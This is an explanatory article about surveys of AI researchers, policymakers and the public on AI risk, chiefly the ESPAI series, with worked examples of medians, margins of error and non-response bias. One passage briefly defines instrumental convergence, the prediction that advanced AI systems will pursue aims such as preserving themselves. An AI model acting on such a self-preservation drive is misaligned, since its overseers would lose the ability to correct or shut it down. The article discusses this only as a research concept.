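# Surveys of AI researchers, policymakers and the public as a way to track opinion about AI risk

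## What do surveys of opinion about AI risk measure, and who runs them?

Surveys of opinion about AI risk measure what harm people expect or fear from artificial intelligence, from false news and lost jobs to human extinction. Research groups and polling organisations survey the people who build AI, officials, specialists in AI governance and the public. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) has run since 2016. In *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the research project AI Impacts calls it the largest and longest-running series of its kind. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, recalls in its *FAQ* that the paper on the first round was the sixteenth most discussed in the world in 2017.

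In the most quoted question from ESPAI, researchers estimate the probability that future progress in AI will end in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered it in October 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). The next round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. In that round, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report.

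The mean is far above the median because some of the answers are very high. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. Suppose five researchers answer 1, 1, 5, 10 and 64%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, the same as in the 2023 survey. If the highest answer were 100% instead of 64%, the mean would rise to 23.4% and the median would still be 5%. Neither figure shows how much the respondents disagree. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles for the December 2024 round, which divide the ordered answers into four equal parts: 1%, 10% and 25%. So a quarter of the researchers put the danger at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

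The 5% summarises what 1,321 people said they believed in one month of 2023. An insurer can estimate how often houses in a valley flood by counting houses and past floods, but there is no record of civilisations that built advanced AI from which to count the ones that met disaster. Portfolio makes the same point about the 2024 figures, which are estimates of an unprecedented risk and not measured frequencies. Grace and colleagues describe the answers as educated guesses, from people who are experts in AI research and not in forecasting.

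The procedure yields a number from almost any respondent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the results of putting the ESPAI question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models' figure is similar to the researchers', but this similarity does not make either figure correct.

Such a survey can still directly settle a dispute about what people believe. AI Impacts says it runs ESPAI partly because commentators often assumed that nobody who works in AI was worried about extinction. If the respondents are at all typical of their field, that assumption is false, even if all their guesses turn out to be badly wrong.

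### Forecasts, worry, policy preferences and trust

The extinction question calls for a forecast, as do questions about when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. A forecast can be right or wrong, or at least more or less accurate, and someone can eventually score it if its date is near enough.

Questions about worry differ from forecasts of risk, although journalists often report the two together. In 2023 AI Impacts gave 1,345 researchers eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues concede that a respondent might choose "extreme" because a scenario is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that the answers don't show which. A person can also forecast a serious risk and worry mostly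 about something else. Portfolio cites another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. That result is consistent with a median forecast of 5 or 10%, since respondents were choosing their main concern and not estimating a probability.

In questions about policy preferences, respondents choose between courses of action. In the questionnaire for the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026), a project that polls US states and congressional districts, people favour or oppose proposals to regulate AI programs that decide on insurance claims, loans and hiring. Such preferences cannot be reliably inferred from forecasts, because someone who gives extinction a 10% chance may still not want to slow AI down. In the 2024 ESPAI, 34% of the researchers said faster global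 AI progress would make them most optimistic, and 34% said slower progress would. A commenter on Hanania's essay observes that forecasters who see little danger may be counting on governments to regulate AI, in which case their low estimates are not an argument against regulation.

Finally, trust is an attitude towards someone or something in particular, such as a chatbot's answers, the company that sells the chatbot, or the agency that is supposed to supervise the company. Trust need not match behaviour. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of US adults, found that trust in AI remained low while use of it rose.

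### Whom the pollsters ask

Surveys often question four groups, for different reasons. AI researchers know the technology at first hand. Policymakers may know much less about it, but their beliefs matter because they act on them. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organisation, surveyed local US officials in 2022 and 2023, according to the staff profile *Noemi Dreksler*. Governance specialists study or manage the risks themselves. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in a Delphi study, in which respondents answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of the group. Pollsters survey the public, which has no special knowledge, because it votes and would bear the consequences.

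When a headline begins with "experts" or "people", it matters a great deal which group it means. In a survey that Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, ran for its 2025 report, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, against 17% of US adults; Portfolio quotes both figures. The groups can also overlap. GovAI surveyed 51 "leading experts" from AI companies, universities and civil society about safety practices, and some of them might have belonged to two of the four groups.

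### From a group of people to a percentage

A survey's population is the group it is meant to describe. Pollsters can rarely write to everyone in the population, so they work from a list called the sampling frame. For the 2024 ESPAI, the population was, loosely, AI researchers, and the frame was 19,874 e-mail addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues (five conferences and a journal). The frame can differ from the population. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks this frame probably contains too few researchers from the companies building the most advanced systems, because these companies publish less and less at such venues.

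Of the 19,874 people invited, 2,052 replied, a response rate of 10%. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580. A low response rate biases the result only if the people who reply think differently from those who do not. This non-response bias can be large. Suppose 1,000 people receive an invitation, 100 reply, and 50 of these call AI a grave danger. The survey's result is 50%, but if only a fifth of the 900 who did not reply hold that view, the true share is 23%.

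How people come to be in a sample matters at least as much as how many of them there are. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random with known chances, for instance from a list of home addresses. In an opt-in sample, people volunteer. Volunteering may have affected the answers at a Harvard University event, where the organisers asked the audience a close copy of the ESPAI extinction question. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, roughly three times the researchers' 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to the audience having selected itself. But the populations also differed, the wording had changed slightly, people ticked ranges instead of writing numbers, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to volunteering alone.

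Interviews are an extreme case of unrepresentative sampling. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published conversations with twelve present and former employees of AI companies, one of whom put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, says Palisade acknowledges that the group is unrepresentative, because it approached people through its own contacts and mostly those with something to say agreed to talk. The interviews may be worth hearing, but a percentage calculated from them would not show how common a view is among AI company employees.

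Pollsters can correct some imbalances after a survey by weighting the responses, also called poststratification. Suppose graduates make up 60% of a sample but 40% of the population, and 30% of graduates and 50% of non-graduates are worried about AI. The unweighted result is 38% worried. To match the population, the pollster counts each graduate as 40/60, or about 0.67, and each non-graduate as 60/40, or 1.5, which raises the result to 42%. This works only for traits that the pollster has measured and whose shares of the population are known. If worried graduates are more likely to respond than calm ones, weighting by education will not correct that bias.

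### Sampling error

Even a perfect random draw gives a slightly different result each time. For a share p in a random sample of n people, the usual size of this variation, the standard error, is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

With n = 1,000 and p = 0.5, the standard error is the square root of 0.25/1,000, which is 0.0158, or about 1.6 percentage points. In about 95 out of 100 samples, the sample's share will fall within 1.96 standard errors, or 3.1 points, of the population's share. Newspapers print this figure as the "margin of error". For a share of 10%, the margin shrinks to 1.9 points. Because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many people.

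Small surveys have wide margins of error. In October 2026 the online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, and almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The margin of error for a sample that size is about 9.5 percentage points either way, so the true share could be anything from 30 to 50%. Even this range assumes that Cybernews sampled at random from the population it had in mind.

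The margin-of-error formula covers only random sampling error. It leaves out errors from people who were never on the list, people who did not reply, leading questions, and respondents who misunderstood the question or answered carelessly to finish quickly. Weighting usually adds variation that the simple version of the formula also leaves out, so a published margin of three points is best read as a minimum. At Harvard, an audience ten times as large would have cut the sampling error to about a third, but most likely would not have changed the gap between the audience and the researchers.

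### Asking again

Pollsters follow opinion over time by repeating a survey in rounds, or waves. In a repeated cross-section, they ask a new set of people the same questions each time. AI Impacts runs ESPAI this way, and almost all the questions in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) are the same as in 2016 and 2022. In a panel, pollsters go back to the same people. IWM Tübingen, a German research institute, sent its *AI Trends Wave6 Survey* to people who had taken part in the previous five waves, and offered ten dollars to anyone who completed all six.

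A panel survey questions the same people in every wave, so it can detect changes of opinion that cancel out in the total. Suppose 40% of respondents are worried in two successive waves. Repeated cross-sections, which sample different people each time, can't show whether everyone kept the same view or whether a tenth of the people became worried while another tenth stopped worrying. But people drop out of panels, and those who stay for six waves of questions about AI may be unusually interested in the subject.

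### The organisations

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The project is still active in late 2026, but its newest answers are almost two years old and AI Impacts lists no later survey.

GovAI has surveyed more kinds of people than any other group here. It has surveyed machine-learning researchers since at least 2019, as well as governance experts, local US officials and the public in Europe and the United States. It is unclear whether GovAI still has a survey programme. Noemi Dreksler, who led the work, has moved to its risk management team and now researches company practices and the evaluation of AI systems.

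Rethink Priorities, a research organisation founded in 2018, has polled US adults about AI risk and AI policy since 2023.

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected forecasts of AI catastrophe since 2022 from subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments). Its current series, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), also includes the public. Insider.gr's Greek version of a September 2026 Bloomberg article describes a round in late spring about the chance that AI will cause the death of at least a tenth of the world's population.

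Pew Research Center has canvassed experts about AI since at least 2018. It prepared a questionnaire for a study of both the US public and AI experts (Pew Research Center, 2025), and it still surveys the public through a standing panel of US adults. Pew asked the AI questions in *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (Pew Research Center, 2026) from 17 to 23 February 2026, as part of a larger survey.

Members of Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab and their collaborators built AI SHARE, a database of questions from other people's surveys. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, by Dreksler, Law and colleagues, presents the database alongside an overview of public attitudes in Britain and the United States. According to an article for Brookings, AI SHARE holds about 1,800 questions from 218 studies of public opinion between 2014 and 2023 and is continuously updated. Anyone planning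 a new poll can look there for an existing question and reuse its exact wording so that the two results can be compared.

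## How are AI researchers surveyed, and what have they said since 2016?

Most figures that journalists quote about AI researchers' opinions come from ESPAI. AI Impacts describes the procedure mainly for the October 2023 round, the largest of the four, with 2,778 respondents.

### Finding the researchers

Machine-learning researchers publish most of their work at conferences, so a leading conference's author list is a reasonable directory of people active in the field. In 2022 AI Impacts took everyone who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the top machine-learning conferences, and randomly divided them between its own survey and another group's. It looked for e-mail addresses in the papers, other public data and the records of earlier surveys, and wrote to about 4,271 people.

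For its 2023 survey, the project added three more conferences, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and wrote to about 20,000 people. According to AI Impacts, researchers often rank AAAI and IJCAI a little below the other three conferences in the survey. The two also cover a wider range of AI topics, so the 2023 population was broader than the 2022 one as well as larger.

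AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach, rather than choosing people it considers experts or posting a link for researchers to pass on, so that outsiders can see who was eligible. The rule is crude, though, because a doctoral student with one accepted paper counts for as much as the head of a laboratory.

### Getting them to answer

Researchers receive an announcement of the survey, then an invitation, then several reminders. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. If it had mentioned extinction, people who worry about extinction might have been more likely to take part than people who find the idea silly. The vague wording makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out, because recipients could follow links to earlier rounds and some recognised the organisers' names.

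Respondents are paid about $50 for roughly 15 minutes, or $200 an hour, so paying 2,000 people costs about $100,000. Reminders also raise the response rate considerably. In 2022 AI Impacts sent invitations with different logos, and each version got responses from 8 or 9% of recipients. After several reminders, the response rate was about 17%.

Before each round, the project tests its questions on people who explain aloud how they interpret each question and reach their answer. This can reveal misunderstandings that the answers alone would not. For example, a tester might interpret a question about when a machine "could be built" as being about when shops will sell it, yet still give a year that looks normal.

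### Why so few people answer any one question

AI Impacts showed most questions in its 2023 survey to a random 5 to 50% of the 2,778 respondents, because it wanted to ask far more than anyone would answer in fifteen minutes. Some questions therefore got only a few hundred answers, and critics wrongly concluded that the other respondents had skipped them. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. They most often skipped the one about how many years it would take before machines could do the job of an AI researcher, but 90% of those who saw it still answered.

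The extinction question, for example, has three versions, and each respondent sees one of them. In 2023, about half the respondents got the general version, which asks about "future AI advances" without further conditions, and 1,321 people answered it. About a quarter got a version limited to the next hundred years, and another quarter got one about humans failing to control advanced AI. Overall, 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions, so the three quarters of the sample missing from the hundred-year results are mostly people who were shown a different version.

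Random assignment makes the group that sees each question representative of everyone who took the survey, except for sampling error, but it doesn't make the people who took the survey representative of the field. For a share near 50%, the margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points with 1,321 answers, 3.8 points with 660, and 8.3 points with the 139 people who would see a question shown to 5% of the 2023 sample.

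Respondents who quit partway through could also distort the results, but in 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the last page. AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the 5% who quit were the least worried respondents, and the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

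Random assignment can also be used to test whether a question's wording affects the answers. If two random groups get different wordings and their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording must be responsible. For this reason, AI Impacts keeps several versions of its main questions in every round.

### When machines will match people

ESPAI asks about two similar-sounding milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives once machines working without human help can do every task to a higher standard than people, and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives once people could build machines that outdo human workers in the same two ways in any occupation. Both definitions concern what is feasible, so a society could reach FAOL and still employ people because of law, habit or preference.

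Some respondents receive three years and give a probability for each. Others receive three probabilities and give a year for each. Either way, a respondent supplies three points, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to them, using the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves whose cumulative form starts at zero and climbs towards 100%. It then averages the curves of all N respondents:

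F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N.

Each respondent gives the probability that a milestone will arrive by a given year, and these answers are combined into a group probability. Newspapers report the year in which the group probability passes 50%. If three researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of arriving by 2047, the group probability would be 50% and the published date would be 2047, although only one of the three gave it a 50% chance by that year. Real answers are at least this scattered. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* shows that almost every combination of date and probability is roughly endorsed by some respondent.

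The main results of the four rounds are as follows. The last column gives answers to the general extinction question.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Year with a 50% chance of FAOL | Extinction or similar: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2138 | not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% (16.2%) |
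| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 10% (18.3%) |

The HLMI dates come from Portfolio, which gives 2059 as the 2022 survey's date. Grace and colleagues describe the 2023 survey's date as 13 years earlier than the previous one, which would make the 2022 survey's date 2060, but the one-year difference is too small to matter.

In 2016 the researchers' combined forecast put HLMI 45 years away, and at the end of 2024 it put HLMI 18 years away. Most of that change came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when the forecast date moved twelve or thirteen years earlier in little more than a year. The FAOL date has also come closer since 2022, from 142 years away to 74, but it is still 56 years later than the HLMI date. This gap is odd, since machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, though the definitions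 and the form of the questions may contribute.

A government preparing for HLMI might care more about the year by which it has a 10% chance of arriving than about the 50% year, which draws most of the attention. In the combined 2023 forecast, HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, while FAOL had a 10% chance by 2037. The researchers also forecast narrower milestones. They thought there was at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website and fine-tune a large language model (adapt an existing model by training it further).

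### The chance of extinction or something as bad

Besides the three versions of the extinction question, ESPAI has an older question about how good or bad the long-run effects of HLMI would be. Respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the worst. This is the only one of the four questions that goes back to 2016. AI Impacts gives these medians for the first three rounds:

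| Respondents estimate the probability of | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" outcome of HLMI, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | not asked | 10% | 10% |
| Future AI advances causing the same within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% |

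Between 2016 and 2023, the date by which researchers expected high-level machine intelligence moved fourteen years earlier, but these medians barely changed, so researchers as a group did not come to think it more dangerous.

The question about control has the highest median, although losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. It would be a mistake for one person to give the narrower event a higher probability than the broader one. But different people answered the two versions, so it's possible that no respondent was inconsistent.

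None of the four questions is only about literal extinction. AI Impacts chose broader wording to include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, so it cannot tell how much of the 5% reflects extinction. It suspects the share is low, since some respondents described other disasters in their free-text answers. Headlines reporting a "5% risk of extinction" therefore overstate what respondents said.

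### The round of December 2024

AI Impacts published the first results of the 2023 round in January 2024, about three months after the researchers answered. The next round's results took 21 months to appear. In an October 2025 post, AI Impacts still described them as "coming soon" and defended publishing results ahead of journals because it considered them much more interesting sooner than later.

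The project removed 472 of the 2,052 people who replied, almost a quarter, because it had invited them by mistake. This makes the 10% response rate approximate. The rate among the intended recipients was still about 10% if a similar fraction of all the invitations went to the wrong people, but it was higher if people invited by mistake mostly ignored the message.

Portfolio reports answers to the general question about extinction or similar disempowerment separately, then combines all three versions of the question. The combined mean was 18.2%, across 1,489 answers from 94% of the respondents. Of these researchers, 51% put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more. AI Impacts reported at the time that between a third and a half of researchers had answered 10% or more in 2023, depending on the question.

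SMARTmania also gives the combined median as 10%, but only a narrow majority of respondents answered 10% or more. If about two dozen of the 1,489 had answered 5% instead, the median would have been lower. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then double after a fairly small shift in opinion. The mean answer to the general question rose by only about two percentage points, which is one reason to be cautious about the apparent doubling.

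### Hopes, worries and policy

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought HLMI more likely to turn out well than badly. AI Impacts points out that nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That group makes up about a third of all respondents. Grace and colleagues also found that 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

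These views are compatible, just as a patient may expect an operation to succeed and still be frightened by a one-in-twenty chance of dying. So nobody can sort the researchers into optimists and "doomers" from one answer, and a newspaper could present the same person as either.

In the 2024 round AI Impacts asked again about specific scenarios over the next thirty years. Portfolio gives the share of researchers who thought each deserved substantial or extreme concern:

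| Scenario | Share in 2024 |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| Manipulation of public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools such as engineered viruses; authoritarian rulers control their populations; inequality grows | 69–72% each |
| A powerful AI system has badly set goals | 46% |

False information also ranked first in 2023. The scenarios near the top of the table are already happening, while the one at the bottom requires AI more powerful than any that existed in 2024. Still, 46% is a large share for a scenario that critics of the field often dismiss as science fiction.

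Question order might also affect such answers, because someone who has just read about extinction may find everything else trivial or more alarming. According to AI Impacts, about half the respondents in 2023 saw the everyday scenarios before the survey had mentioned extinction.

In 2024, 72% of the researchers wanted more or much more research on AI safety. They were evenly split between wanting faster and slower AI progress, while 29% chose the current pace. According to Portfolio, the share choosing "much slower" had grown from 5% to 9%. Researchers can support safety research without giving anything up, and some of the money might even go to their own field. A slower pace would have drawbacks for many of them, which may partly explain the even split.

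More recent data is scarce. Playtech describes an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, in which 48.5% expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run and 29% expected a bad one. The poll again found both optimism and pessimism, but it used different questions and recruited participants differently, so it does not extend the ESPAI series.

### Trust, weapons and publication

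In 2019 GovAI surveyed AI researchers about whom they trusted and what work they would refuse to do, whereas ESPAI mostly collects forecasts. GovAI wrote to 3,030 researchers in September and October, and 524 (17%) answered. It modelled its sampling frame on that of the first ESPAI. Most of the researchers it contacted had papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018. Another group had published at the two conferences in 2015 and taken part in the 2016 ESPAI. GovAI published its findings on ethics and governance in 2021.

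The survey followed a period of protest inside technology companies. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in Project Maven, a computer-vision project of the US Department of Defense. Skilled AI researchers were scarce and hard to replace, so their opinions about military work could affect what companies did.

GovAI asked what researchers would do if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Of the respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25% said they would speak out to the media or online. A large majority opposed any AI researcher doing such work. Respondents objected much less to other military uses of AI, and least to logistics software. A question about "military AI" in general would have missed this difference, because some respondents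 would have thought of drones and others of supply lorries.

Resigning means losing a salary and perhaps a visa, so the share who would actually leave is probably smaller than the 31% who said they would. The figure might still be useful to an employer, since it shows that opposition would extend beyond a few activists.

GovAI asked researchers how much they trusted various institutions to develop and use AI in the public interest. Researchers placed the most trust in international and scientific organisations, a moderate amount in most Western technology companies, and little in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook.

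GovAI also asked about publication norms, which govern what results researchers release and in what form. Machine-learning researchers usually publish quickly and openly, but a majority of those surveyed thought that institutions in the field should review work for possible harms before its release. Most also wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, as ESPAI respondents did in 2024.

GovAI compared the researchers' answers with those from its 2018 survey of US adults. The two groups disagreed most about the US military, which the public trusted more than most other institutions and the researchers trusted very little. This gap may reflect the researchers' nationalities as well as their knowledge of the technology. The public sample was entirely American, but the researchers came from many countries, and those outside the US may distrust its military for reasons unrelated to machine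 learning. To separate the effects of expertise and nationality, GovAI would have to compare American researchers with the American public.

The same 2019 survey also collected forecasts of AI progress. The survey team changed the definition of HLMI and reworded many other questions, so AI Impacts considers much of the data not directly comparable with its own, and the forecasts don't fill the gap between 2016 and 2022 in the ESPAI series.

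The later survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which 3% named existential risk as their main worry, also compared researchers with the public. The two groups differed, particularly over the benefits of AI, but had similar views on which risks deserve priority, although the survey's designers had expected marked differences of opinion.

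## Do the researchers who answer speak for those who do not?

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2023 did not answer, and about 90% did not in 2024. A commenter on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results, who also conducts surveys, argued that non-respondents probably think differently from respondents. The commenter reasoned that many AI researchers aren't very worried about AI's dangers, so they may never have opened the survey, and would have given lower estimates of the risk if they had. The commenter added that leading medical journals would reject such a survey, since *JAMA* asks for a response rate above 60% and the *BMJ* above 65%. A computer science professor who took worries about AI seriously had also told the commenter that the results did not match what colleagues said in conversation. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* brought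 the possibility of a bias towards alarm to a much larger readership.

### How far off could the results be?

Suppose 15% of the people invited answer a survey, and half of them hold some view. They make up 7.5% of everyone invited. If none of the people who stayed silent share the view, the true share is 7.5%, and if all of them do, it is 92.5%. In general, with a response rate r and a share p among the respondents, the true share lies between

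rp and rp + (1 − r).

The 2024 survey had a 15% response rate, and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome. Among everyone invited, the share who would give that answer could be as low as about 8%, if none of the nonrespondents would, or as high as about 93%, if all of them would. The gap between these limits is always 1 − r, where r is the response rate, so here it is 85 percentage points however many people answered. When fewer than half of those invited respond, the nonrespondents' answers could put the median anywhere from 0 to 100%.

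Even if a survey meets the medical journals' threshold, this problem remains. If 60% respond and half of them hold a view, the share among everyone invited could still be anywhere from 30% to 70%. AI Impacts defends its response rate by citing a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, in which the median rate across 199 surveys was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. AI Impacts' rate was therefore not unusually low, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased result.

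The worst case is also very unlikely, since it requires every non-respondent to be on the same side. A more useful calculation supposes that people who hold the view are k times as likely to respond as people who do not. The true share is then

p / (p + k(1 − p)).

If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely as the others to respond in 2024 (k = 2), their true share would be 0.51 / (0.51 + 2 × 0.49), or about 34%. About 15% of the more worried researchers would have answered, against 7.5% of the others. Other values of k give the following results.

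| Likelihood of responding if one puts the risk at 10% or more, relative to everyone else | True share putting it at 10% or more |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 68% |
| Equally likely | 51% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 41% |
| Twice as likely | 34% |
| Three times as likely | 26% |

Another commenter on the announcement did a similar exercise with the 2023 results and thought even a doubling was implausible. The largest differences AI Impacts had measured between demographic groups, such as academics and industry staff, were about 1.5 to 1, and the commenter expected opinions about risk to matter no more than that. This argument by analogy could be wrong, but it gives some idea of how large a bias would be surprising.

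The median is fairly resistant to moderate response bias. About a quarter of the 2024 respondents put the risk at 1% or less. For the median among all researchers to be 1% rather than 10%, those who put the risk above 1% would have to have been about three times as likely to respond as those who put it at 1% or less.

### What AI Impacts' checks rule out

The 2023 invitation did not mention risk, so most recipients could not have accepted or declined because of the extinction questions. Some could have discovered those questions by opening the survey, and AI Impacts reports that about 15% of the people who looked at the survey questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages before the survey required an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even if everyone who left held a low estimate of the risk, including them would only lower a 50% share of respondents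 with higher estimates to about 42%.

But the invitation did reveal that the survey was about the future, and vague wording can't prevent the bias this may cause. Researchers who enjoy speculating about where AI is heading may be more eager to answer than those who think such forecasts are a waste of time, and they may also expect AI to have larger effects, both good and bad.

The reputation of AI Impacts is less likely to have attracted worried people. In 2016, when hardly anyone had heard of the project, the response rate was higher than in 2023, yet the median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was the same 5%.

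The low drop-out rate shows that few unconcerned researchers started the survey and then left in irritation. AI Impacts also argues that few people can have stayed away because they expected questions about extinction, since if such questions put many people off, more respondents would have quit on reaching them. This second inference is weaker, because someone who has already answered several pages and expects $50 has a reason to continue that someone deleting the invitation e-mail does not have.

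AI Impacts has better evidence from asking respondents how much they had previously thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. In 2023, those who answered "very little" or "a little" gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar, the same as the whole sample. People who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey because of it. Only 10.3% of respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs. AI safety researchers would presumably choose that answer, so they can't have been much more than a tenth of the sample. It is therefore very unlikely that campaigners produced the 5% median.

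The check cannot rule out a bias among people who have thought little about the subject. A researcher can feel uneasy about AI without having read about extinction, and uneasy people may respond more often than cheerful ones. The check also covers only the median. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers, so if too many of them responded, the mean could be slightly too high.

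AI Impacts also looked up demographic details for a large number of non-respondents in 2023. Grace and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates, but women responded at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes in either direction. Women made up about 10% of the people invited and about 6.6% of the sample. Even if the share putting the risk at 10% or more were 20 points lower among women than among men, correcting the imbalance would change the overall share by less than one point. People who had been undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their underrepresentation makes the survey slightly understate the probabilities researchers give to extinction.

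Like weighting, these comparisons can't detect a bias that exists within every demographic group. If the more worried researchers in each group were twice as likely to respond, the groups' response rates could still look normal.

Some people decline because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had not taken part. Only twelve used it, and two of them wanted to avoid consequences they expected from the research, such as support for slowing AI down. AI Impacts thinks about 10% of non-respondents could have declined because of their opinions, though it doubts the figure is that high. If that 10% all put the risk below 10%, and the remaining non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true share putting the risk at 10% or more in 2024 would be 46% instead of 51%. The twelve explanations are very weak evidence for the first assumption and no evidence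 for the second.

A more direct test would be to pick non-respondents at random and pursue them with phone calls and much larger payments. If 60% of them eventually answered, the worst-case range after a survey with a 15% response rate would shrink from 85 points to 34, ignoring sampling error. A few hundred such answers would be better evidence about non-response bias than several thousand more from another ordinary round, but they might be hard to get. When the commenter who raised the objection suggested offering $100 to a smaller sample, AI Impacts replied that it had already tried $100 and that, if anything, this had lowered the response rate. It still lists paying some people much more than $50 as something it could do.

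### Who counts as an expert?

Even if everyone responded, a survey would only cover the people on its list, and each research group draws up its list differently. AI Impacts uses researchers who have published at six leading venues. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, 3% of whom named existential risk as their main worry. Its list was made up of people who had written preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review. The team at University College London (UCL) therefore reached scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study its effects. Thirty-two respondents said their job did not involve AI at all.

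Pew Research Center compiled a list of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences and surveyed only those living in the United States. Pew included conferences for groups underrepresented in the field, partly to compare men and women.

A person can meet any of these definitions and know little about arguments that AI is dangerous. Field (2025) surveyed 111 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). All of them knew at least a little about machine-learning algorithms, but 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as preserving themselves.

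The people least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated weakly (−0.23) with agreement that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in agreement.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so concern could also lead to knowledge. Field's recruitment may also explain part of the correlation between the two. Most invitees were NeurIPS authors, but most of the safety researchers came from a single AI safety fellowship. They knew the concepts well and were much more concerned than the others, so including even ten of them would strengthen the correlation.

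Field also ran an experiment in which participants read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three contained warnings about advanced technology and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read. A short passage can't convey a whole literature, but the result gives little support to the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments.

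If researchers who know the safety literature are more concerned, a survey that attracts them will exaggerate concern among AI researchers as a whole. Field admits this could have happened in his survey, which had a response rate of about 10%. In ESPAI, however, the respondents who had thought least about the subject had the same median answer as everyone else.

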